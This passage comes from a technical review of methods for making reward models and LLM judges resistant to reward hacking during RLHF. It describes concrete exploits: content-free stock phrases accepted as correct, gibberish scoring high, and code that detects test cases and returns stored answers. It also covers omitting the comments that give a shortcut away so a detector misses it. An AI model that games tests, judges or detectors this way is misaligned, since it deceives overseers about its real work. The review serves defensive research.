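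DynaCF, applied to Nvidia's HelpSteer3 pairs, raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 69.0% to 73.1% on RM-Bench, a test of whether style misleads a reward model. On the hardest part, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points. Training took about 12% more computation. These results measure only the reward models' accuracy, and no policy was optimised against their scores.

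In one ablation, the researchers also trained on the edited responses as ordinary preference pairs, and the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, depending on how much weight those pairs had. In another, they fixed the pairs' weights before training began, and accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with no reweighting. Weights set that early can't reflect which pairs will encourage shortcuts, because the model hasn't learned any yet.

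The extra penalty is meant for pairs whose order flips when the style is removed, but as written it applies whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was negative too. It therefore also reduces the weight of pairs that the model already gets wrong. Some of these pairs are mislabeled, but others are the misleading pairs that could correct a bias towards polish.

Another approach keeps the same pairs but changes the training objective. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training discourages correlation between the quality output and length, and only the quality output is used as the reward. In DPO experiments by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, ODIN raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 48.3%, close to RRM's 52.5%, and produced shorter answers than either RRM or the baseline.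 In those by Srivastava and colleagues, it lowered the corrected rate from 52.4% to 41.5% and the uncorrected rate from 77.7% to 38.5%.

One possible reason is that a score can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it. If quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are measured in standard deviations and their true correlation is $\rho$, removing the part of quality that length predicts leaves $q - \rho\ell$. With $\rho = 0.5$, an answer two standard deviations longer than an equally good one scores one point lower. So if good answers do tend to be longer, forcing the correlation to zero penalises length. ODIN also handles only the feature its designers chose, whereas RRM and Crome aim to cover features nobody has named.

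### When a rewrite changes more than it should

The responses in a counterfactual pair should differ in only one property, but language models rarely change just one when they rewrite a response. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and cortisol. It adds information and jargon as well as words, so a preference for it does not prove a bias towards length.

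Crome's rewrites have the same problem. In an example about the causes of global warming, the version with worse clarity omits the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat, which makes it less complete and shorter. The version with better accuracy adds an explanation of the greenhouse effect, which makes it longer. If rewrites that improve a response tend to lengthen it and those that worsen it tend to shorten it, the new pairs will again teach the reward model that longer is better. The ties under unrelated prompts are supposed to prevent this, but they have the same loophole as RRM's.

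Srivastava and colleagues support Crome with a proof that, in a simplified model, errors in the learned reward depend mainly on the number of true qualities and hardly at all on the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a quality leaves every spurious feature unchanged, so it does not cover rewrites that change both. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real rewrites are imperfect and can add noise.

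Rewriting a response can also introduce the rewriter's style, which is another unintended change. Crome uses rewritten responses on both sides of its pairs, with improved ones chosen and worsened ones rejected. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining pairs, the rewritten response is always the rejected one, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing instead of flattery or jargon. Running the chosen response through a neutral rewrite would remove that clue, much as the second rewrite does in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs.

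Automatic checks catch some of these errors. DynaCF discards an edit if it keeps less than 55% of the original words (85% for mathematics), or if it loses a number from mathematics or code. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, because changing "10 minutes" to "5 minutes" in the egg answer keeps nearly every word but makes the answer wrong. For rewrites by a language model, a developer can also compare the average length, formatting and tone of the chosen and rejected responses before training. If any of these differs noticeably, the pairs contain a new shortcut.

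### Features that nobody listed

The pairs built by Bharadwaj and colleagues correct only the features on their list, so retraining against jargon doesn't protect against an unneeded disclaimer or a made-up citation. RRM corrects for more features, because shuffling responses between prompts balances every property that depends only on the response, including ones no researcher has noticed. Crome specifies only the qualities that should count.

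This protection covers only some kinds of flattery. "Great question!" can open an answer to any prompt, so borrowed pairs can expose it as an artefact. But when a user writes that modern art is lazy and the response agrees, the agreement depends on both the prompt and the response. If the same response is paired with a question about eggs, the agreement disappears and only an off-topic answer remains. RRM's causal diagram therefore counts agreeing with the user as part of how well a response serves the prompt. The second rule even rewards agreement, since a response that echoes the user is clearly on topic. Borrowed pairs would also fail to expose responses that restate the question or add plausible but false details about the subject.

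Crome can catch such a feature only if its list of qualities includes something that the feature damages. A false detail damages accuracy, so pairs that vary accuracy should help, but unwarranted agreement on a matter of taste may not damage anything on the list. Srivastava and colleagues say it is still an open question how well Crome handles spurious features very different from any in its training pairs. Finding such features requires searching for bad responses that score highly.

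### When length, format or agreement is warranted

A property can be spurious for one prompt and essential for another. The prompt in the global warming example asks for a table, and Gemini listed format among the qualities that matter. The worsened version runs the table together into plain text, so it should lose to the original. A reward model trained to ignore formatting in every case would score the two equally. Crome therefore has an advantage over a fixed list of bad features, because it lists the qualities that matter separately for each prompt.

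RRM has a related problem with properties that matter whatever the prompt, such as safety. Its second rule can make a harmful response the winner because it is on topic, and its third can label a safe response and an unsafe one as equal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering out such pairs with a safety model, but leave that to future work. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, RRM's safety accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.7%, which is consistent with such pairs doing harm, although RRM improved safety in Liu and colleagues' own tests.

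Before correcting a reward model's preference for a feature, developers can measure whether people share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preference for list formatting was about as strong as the reward models', so penalising it moved the models away from human judgement. Measuring human preferences on a hundred counterfactual pairs first would have ruled out that correction. This check is less decisive for flattery, because people do like some of it and a developer may want a reward model that favours it less than people do.

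Pairs can separate agreement from correctness by keeping the same two responses and changing the prompt. For example, one user writes, "I think a firm yolk takes 10 minutes. Is that right?" and another writes the same with 5 minutes. Both prompts are paired with the responses "Yes, that's right" and "No, that's wrong." The chosen response is "Yes, that's right" for the first user and "No, that's wrong" for the second, so a reward model that always favours agreement, or always penalises it, gets only half of the pairs right. The same method works for length if a short and a long response are paired with one prompt that asks for a quick answer and another that asks for a full explanation. The method requires knowing which answer is correct, or how much detail the user wants, so it suits factual questions and explicit instructions better than matters of taste.

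## Finding responses that fool the reward model and training on them

Rewriting responses one feature at a time corrects only the faults that somebody thought to vary. A developer can instead search for responses that the reward model overrates, whatever the reason, and train on those:

1. Search for responses that score high but may be bad.
2. Confirm that they are bad.
3. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with an acceptable response to the same prompt.
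4. Retrain the reward model, then search again.

The reward model orders these pairs wrongly, so they have large gradient weights, and mistakes in the second step do a lot of damage. If a response scored high because it was excellent, labelling it rejected trains the reward model to penalise quality.

### A high score is usually deserved

Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response at the 99th percentile of scores then has only a 1% chance of being worse than average. A developer who labeled every top-scoring response as the rejected one would mislabel nearly all the pairs.

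A second reward model can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Under the same assumptions, a response that scores one standard deviation above average on the first model and three below average on the second has a 95% chance of being worse than average.

### Adv-RM trains a policy to split two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built their method, Adv-RM, on this kind of disagreement. Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from a second one, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy on the reward

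$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\gamma\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $r_1$ score of the starting policy's responses to that prompt, and $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The weight $\gamma$ is around 10, which steers the search away from responses that both models score highly. Suppose one response scores 4 and 1 on the two models, and another scores 1 and −1.5. The unweighted difference is larger for the first response (3 versus 2.5), although both models rate it above average. With $\gamma=10$, the first gets a reward of −6 and the second gets 16.

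Bukharin and colleagues turn the results into pairs as follows:

1. Collect the responses that the adversarial policy writes throughout its training.
2. Keep a response only if $r_1$ is above the threshold and $r_1-\gamma r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Use it as the rejected response. For the chosen one, take a response from the starting policy that $r_1$ scores above average for that prompt.
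4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

No person checks the labels, so the method depends on disagreement being a sign of low quality. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversarial policy's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of low quality only when it was extreme.

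An attack counted as successful only if the response scored above average on the target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of the training prompts. Its success rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and zero without the threshold. Ordinary policy training, continued for three times as long as was useful, succeeded only 3% of the time, because most of its responses were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Responses borrowed from other prompts, as in RRM, never fooled the target.

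### Who can confirm that a response is bad

Adv-RM also attacked three leading reward models of the time. The table gives the share of attacks in which the target reward model scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one, but the judge ranked the ordinary one higher.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
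| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness, such as rewarding repetition or failing to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't expect adversarial pairs built for one model to fix a different one.

In the second row, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 3 405B confirmed only 24%, possibly because it belongs to the same family as the target and shares some of its errors. A developer who relied on that judge to confirm attacks would discard most of the useful pairs. The human figures also allow a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If a fifth of the rejected responses in the training set were no worse than the chosen ones, as with the 340-billion-parameter target, about 200 of the 1,000 added pairs would be mislabelled or ties.

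### How long reinforcement learning stayed stable

Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the new reward models. They evaluated it on 128 prompts with three judges: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. With human preference data, the judges' ratings continued to show improvement over the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Adv-RM was also more stable than RRM, the strongest of the other methods, and two methods that combine several reward models, one by averaging their scores and the other by subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

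In the synthetic setting, where the gold model supplied the labels, peak gold reward rose only slightly. The main benefit was a much smaller drop after the peak. This is unusually direct evidence that added pairs can delay over-optimisation, because it comes from tracking policies through reinforcement learning instead of testing only the reward model. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it barely reflected the improvement.

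Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the adversarial policy tends to repeat the same few tricks. The method also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, because each round trains another policy.

Adv-RM's main weakness is that it misses errors that both reward models share. Such errors were likely in the synthetic experiments because the two models were trained on the same pairs, only in a different order. Responses from policies trained with Adv-RM did not grow much longer, but the policies might still exploit other biases in the data.

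### REFORM builds wrongly scored responses token by token

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training an adversarial policy with reinforcement learning. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's own scores to guide the writing of each response. To get a bad response that scores high, they start with a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that has learned from reversed preference labels. At each step it proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the token $t$ that maximises

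$$r(x,\,y_{\text{so far}}+t)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{bad}}(t\mid x,\,y_{\text{so far}}).$$

The first term raises the score and the second keeps the text readable. The reward model learned to score complete responses, so its score for an unfinished one is only a rough guide.

REFORM also searches for good responses that the reward model underrates. A policy trained on the correct labels proposes tokens, and the search picks ones that lower the reward model's score. In one case, a user wants help with a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gives 2.1 to a fluent, harmful answer and −1.2 to a refusal full of typos and stray capitals. The refusal becomes the chosen response in a new pair.

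The researchers run both searches on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model orders most confidently, citing earlier evidence that these pairs influence the model most. They keep a good variant only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad variant only if it scores above the original chosen response. They then train a new reward model on both the old and new pairs.

REFORM treats any response written by $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ as bad. The paper uses GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to measure how often this holds on test examples, but not to screen the training pairs. The assumption is easier to defend for safety data, where refusing and complying are very different, than for general chat.

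The two datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and PKU's BeaverTails, a safety dataset:

| | Anthropic | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Pairs with REFORM | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Pairs with RRM | 340,296 | 591,256 |
| Accuracy, original reward model | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, REFORM | 62.7% | 67.0% |

For the robustness test, a language model made good responses wordier, or misspelled, repeated or capitalised the harmful words in them. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of an ordinary reward model or RRM, though capitalisation was an exception. The small losses of ordinary accuracy are within sampling error for a test of 512 pairs. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the new BeaverTails pairs was far more damaging, reducing accuracy to 51.5%, hardly better than chance. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's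 internal state raised that only to 52.3%, so the original pairs need to stay in the training data.

Gemini rated responses as slightly less harmful when best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO used REFORM's reward model instead of the original. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether REFORM delays over-optimisation. Another drawback is that REFORM teaches the reward model to accept garbled refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the text stays fluent because training penalises departures from the starting policy. That protection weakens as optimisation continues, which is when it matters most that the reward model gives bad writing low scores.

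### Training against one attack often leaves others open

Both methods retrain on the failures that one kind of search can find. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how far such training transfers to other attacks. They studied search-engine models as well as reward models because both score text.

Their attacks need no judge to confirm them. Character swaps and deleted words seldom improve a response, so a rejected response should not overtake the chosen one after a series of such edits. Likewise, inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response should not raise its score. For most of their training methods, they make an edited copy $y'$ of each response $y$ and add a penalty to the usual loss:

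$$L=-\log\sigma(m)+w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero once the edited copy scores no higher than the original. Training on the two as an ordinary preference pair would keep widening the gap between their scores, which makes little sense when the only difference is a typo.

The next table shows how often each attack succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. "Guided swaps" use the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, and "plausible swaps" take them from another language model. The combined method also trains on small changes to the numerical representation of each token.

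| Training against | Simple edits | Guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentences | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

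Training against simple edits or swaps hardly helped against inserted sentences. No method did much to stop plausible swaps, although the combined method raised the average number of edits these attacks needed from 49 to 83. The attacks' success rates are high partly because the search was long, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidates at each step.

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning at two strengths of KL penalty. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies with ones trained against an ordinary reward model:

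| KL penalty | Medium-strength training, wins / ties / losses | High-strength training, wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% / 11.1% / 42.6% | 46.5% / 11.0% / 42.5% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% / 14.0% / 39.9% | 45.8% / 15.3% / 38.9% |

The lead is about four points at the weaker penalty and six or seven at the stronger one. All four differences are statistically significant but small, and the advantage did not grow when the policy had more freedom to exploit the reward model. The policies also stayed closer to their starting point, which the researchers take as a sign of reduced reward hacking. It could also mean that the new reward model offered less reward for moving away from it. The comparisons cover only finished policies, so they don't show whether or when quality began to fall.

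The high-strength reward model trained better policies than the ordinary one despite having a higher loss on held-out pairs, so a developer choosing by held-out loss would have picked the wrong model.

Patching known attacks has not stopped reward models from being fooled. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), the top-ranked model on *RewardBench 2* gave a trained attacker's gibberish nearly twice the average score it gave GPT-5's answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal state. During policy training, a response that looks like an exploit gets a lower reward. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, so detecting signs of exploitation may transfer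 better than training against particular edits.

### Judges that accept empty answers

In mathematics and other subjects with known answers, the reward often comes from a language model that compares a response with a reference answer and replies yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run whose collapse revealed a problem with this method. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, usually a stock phrase that announces a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them as correct.

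The researchers built new training examples whose labels were almost certain to be correct. They had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. That sentence usually restates the task ("To solve the problem, we need to find…"), so they labelled all 20,000 as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The training data did not include the ten content-free answers used in the test.

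| Judge | Content-free answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The same 7B model, after the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same 7B model, with the 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The table's last three rows show the effects of ordinary fine-tuning and the truncated answers separately. Ordinary fine-tuning alone removed most of the errors on average and lowered the worst case from 31.0% to 11.5%. Adding the truncated answers lowered the worst case further, to 2.9%. The worst case matters more than the average in reinforcement learning because one answer that fools the judge is enough for a policy to exploit. The new judge's agreement with people hardly changed, and its accuracy on a hard test of answer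 checking rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

Some simpler fixes were unreliable. Prompting the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others. Hiding the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge cut its false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question. Zhao and colleagues do not report a reinforcement-learning run with the retrained judge, so it is unknown what the policy would have exploited next.

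Each of these examples has a single label, but the same idea can produce a preference pair in which the full, correct solution is chosen and its first sentence alone is rejected. Training only on such pairs would also teach the reward model to prefer longer responses, so the data should include other pairs in which the shorter response is better.

### Genuine solutions and cheats that pass the tests

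Cheating is harder to confirm in code, because a program that cheats can pass every test. Suppose a task asks for a function that finds the shortest route between two towns, and the tests check three routes. One program searches the map, while another detects the three test cases and returns stored answers. Both pass, so a rule that builds pairs from test results never compares them. Worse, the rule pairs the cheating program with programs that search the map but fail a test, and labels the cheating program as chosen.

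The missing pair has the genuine solution as the chosen response and the cheat that passes the tests as the rejected one. Since both programs pass, training on the pair should push the reward model to base its scores partly on how each program gets its answers.

That pair alone doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If test-based pairs also train the reward model to score any passing program above a failing one, a genuine solution might score 3, a cheat 1 and an honest failure 0. On a problem the policy can't yet solve, the cheat is the highest-scoring response in the group, and GRPO makes it more likely. The data therefore also need pairs in which an honest failure is preferred to a cheat.

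One way to confirm that a program cheats is to run it on tests its author could not see. *SimHack* (2026) applies a strict version, counting a program as a cheat only if it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test. This avoids most false accusations but misses cheats that pass some hidden tests by luck. A looser rule would wrongly flag honest mistakes, since a program with a bug in one unusual case can also pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point and uses a judge to look for direct evidence of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests.

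When the loophole is known in advance, labels can be very reliable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), people inspected 400 submissions that a rule had labelled as cheats and found that all 400 were. Inspecting only those submissions can't show whether the rule missed other cheats.

### How well models recognise a cheat

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well reward hacks can be detected when the loophole is not known. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of a coding assistant working with a user. Of these, 249 contain no cheating, and the rest cover 54 kinds of cheating, from altered tests to misuse of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records and three software engineers reviewed them, rejecting about a fifth.

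The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when given records in groups and 45% when given them one at a time. These are macro F1 scores, although Deshpande and colleagues at one point describe the 63% as the share of cheats detected. F1 combines the share of flagged records that contain cheats with the share of cheats the model finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for clean records. If half the records contain a cheat, tossing a coin scores 50% and calling everything clean scores 33%, so 45% is very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean record when given records one at a time, but it missed most of the cheats. These models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

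Models tended to excuse a cheat if the user in the record had accepted the work, or if the assistant had been open about what it did. They also dismissed some cheats as poor engineering. They were much better at identifying mechanical cheats, such as changes to the tests, than cheats that depend on what the user meant. Asking a second model may not help much, because the three best models gave the same verdict on 91% of records.

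Every model did better when it read records in groups, especially when most of the group was clean. Showing a judge the suspect program next to a genuine solution may also help, and a developer needs the genuine solution for the preference pair anyway.

Cheats that pass are also rare in ordinary samples. In *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 programs from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a cheating pattern, but 59 of those failed every hidden test. The other was the only one of the 566 passing programs with any sign of cheating, and it also contained a correct algorithm. Suppose a detector catches 60% of cheats and wrongly flags 3% of honest programs. If one passing program in 566 is a cheat, only about 3% of the programs it flags are cheats, compared with 95% if half are. Collecting cheats in an environment with a deliberate loophole is therefore more practical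 than searching ordinary samples for them.

In *hacktrace* (2026), 93% of the cheating solutions include a comment naming the shortcut. A reward model trained on them could learn to penalise the comment rather than the shortcut, and a policy could then keep the shortcut and omit the comment. Stripping comments from both programs in a pair would prevent the reward model from relying on them.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on pairs of genuine solutions and passing cheats. The closest work uses detectors during policy training. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge inspected submissions that had passed the tests, and confirmed cheats received zero reward, the same as failures. The policy therefore gains nothing by cheating if the judge catches it. *hacktrace* instead subtracts a penalty when its detector responds to the code. In longer runs with a strong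 penalty, the results were consistent with honest code losing more to the penalty than it earned by passing. The policy would then do better by submitting nothing, and a reward model trained on mislabelled cheats could create the same incentive.

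## Collecting new pairs as the policy changes

A developer can search for responses that the reward model overrates before reinforcement learning starts, but the policy's updates can keep turning up more of them for as long as training runs. After enough updates, the policy may write responses unlike any in the preference pairs. The remedy that takes the least work is to reweight the old pairs, which requires no new responses or labels. Labelling a few of the policy's latest responses takes more work, and repeating the whole cycle of sampling, labelling, reward-model training and policy training takes the most.

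### Why a fixed set of pairs goes stale

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a reward model that predicts preferences well on responses like those in its pairs may still behave badly on what the optimised policy writes. Collecting more pairs from the original policy doesn't always help. Suppose the true quality of an answer is $4\ell-\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words, so quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. The true margin between two answers is

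$$(\ell-\ell')\,(4-\ell-\ell').$$

Suppose answer quality peaks at 200 words. A 120-word answer is better than an 80-word one, by 2 points per extra hundred words, and a 320-word answer is worse than a 280-word one at the same rate. If the original policy writes about 100 words and the reward model can only learn a straight line, it will score longer answers higher at every length. Collecting more pairs from that policy only makes the estimate of the slope more precise, so training still pushes the policy past 200 words, where quality falls.

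Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited pairs from the original policy usually won't produce the reward model that best fits a later policy's responses, unless the model can represent people's preferences exactly. Training on those pairs instead produces the best fit for the original policy's responses.

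### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues' method keeps the old pairs and labels but multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight. With $\pi_1$ as the original policy and $\pi_i$ as the current one, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the probability of the chosen response has risen from 2% to 6% and that of the rejected one from 4% to 8%. This pair's weight is 3 × 2 = 6. If both responses in another pair have become half as likely, its weight is 0.25, so the first pair now counts 24 times as much. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would generate.

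In the length example, the pairs with the longest answers get the most weight, which lowers the slope. This works only if the original policy wrote some long answers. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 responses. If the original policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million samples, the dataset is more likely than not to contain no examples of it, and reweighting cannot add any.

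Exact weights are also unstable, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If two 50-token summaries each become 10% more likely at every token, the pair's weight is about 14,000. A few pairs would then dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights to

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001},$$

which turns the 6 and 0.25 above into 1.001 and 0.999.

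They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 responses the policy generates, because retraining it after every policy update, though ideal, would take far too much computation. At each retraining, they also reset PPO's optimiser and its value network, which predicts the reward to expect, and from then on measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Retraining more often worked less well, possibly because the value network needs time to become accurate again. Two retrainings lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

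An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied both the training labels and the gold reward. The table shows how often it scored the policy's answers higher than the reference answers in the dataset.

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
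| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the gains on chat could be noise. The chat gains are two to four points from one run each, and repeated runs of the smallest summary model varied by almost three points. In a longer experiment on summaries, the win rate was 71.7% after two retrainings, 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four.

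It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. In a single-run ablation, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%, and the full method with two retrainings reached 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The flattened weights cannot exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still keeps 90% of its weight. Ackermann and colleagues also tried exponents up to 0.03, the largest of which would cut that pair's weight to about 5%, but win rates stayed between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. They report no run in which the reward model was retrained with equal weights, so part of the remaining gain may come simply from replacing the reward model halfway through, before the policy has fully exploited the first one's errors.

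Ackermann and colleagues tested the weights without flattening them in a two-dimensional toy problem, which gives better evidence that the weights themselves help. The retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

The method also requires the original policy's probability for every response in the data. Developers can compute these probabilities if they sampled the pairs from a known model, but public datasets with responses from people, closed models or unnamed sources don't provide them.

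### Labelling a few fresh responses

New responses supply the missing examples, but someone still has to judge them. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that avoids this by using agreement among the policy's own responses. It samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those that agree in meaning, and takes the chosen response from the largest group and the rejected one from another. In their reimplementation, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. If the policy repeats the same mistake across samples, the largest group can be wrong, and the method will then label a wrong response as chosen.

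*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes self-supervised updates to the reward model at every training step, using groups of responses from the current policy. It is hard to see how these updates could correct a flaw that the reward model consistently scores highly, since they involve no outside judgement.

With outside labels, a developer can choose how often to refresh the data. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compare three schedules:

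1. In offline training, all the pairs come from the starting policy.
2. In periodic training, the policy writes a batch of pairs, then both models restart from their initial state and train on all the pairs so far. The batches here contained 25,600 pairs.
3. In online training, the policy writes 64 pairs at a time, and both models receive a small update after each batch.

The best online method tested needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a larger reward model simulated the human labels. The paper's projection that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones goes far beyond the range of its experiments.

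Fresh pairs explain only part of that tenfold saving. The best method also has several output heads that estimate how uncertain the reward model is, and it uses these estimates to choose which two responses to label. To keep training stable, Asghari and colleagues also had to add a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they kept receiving labels on the policy's latest responses.

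### Comparing the policy with a trusted reference

Pairs drawn only from an over-optimised policy can't expose a flaw that all its responses share. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead compare the current policy with a reference policy that does not exploit the reward. They work with simulated control tasks, not language models, and they start from a reward function that a person wrote by hand. Their method learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

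1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better.
3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons so far, then repeat.

One of their tasks is highway traffic, where the original reward is the average speed of the vehicles. The policy learns to make self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that no other cars can merge and slow the traffic down. Suppose a blocking run scores 10 and a reference run, in which the reference policy drives normally, scores 6, but a person prefers the reference run. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising the reference run's score by 5 fits the label as well as lowering the blocking run's score by 5. But raising the reference run's score also rewards any mistakes the reference policy made.

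Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the loss to settle this ambiguity:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + c_1 \times \text{average of } \big[g(a)^2+g(b)^2\big] + c_2 \times \text{average of } g(\text{preferred run})^2.$$

The first average discourages changes to the reward on pairs $a,b$ that the original reward already orders correctly. The second covers pairs that the original reward orders wrongly, and keeps the correction on the preferred run near zero, so the reward of the other run has to fall. Both weights shrink over the rounds, in case the original reward is too low somewhere.

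The tasks were traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world, with labels simulated from a known true reward. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and the final policies outperformed the reference policy. It also worked when the reference was a randomly initialised policy, so the reference need not be good as long as it provides a useful contrast. Removing the extra terms made results worse and less stable. Training for longer against the repaired reward caused no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually fell.

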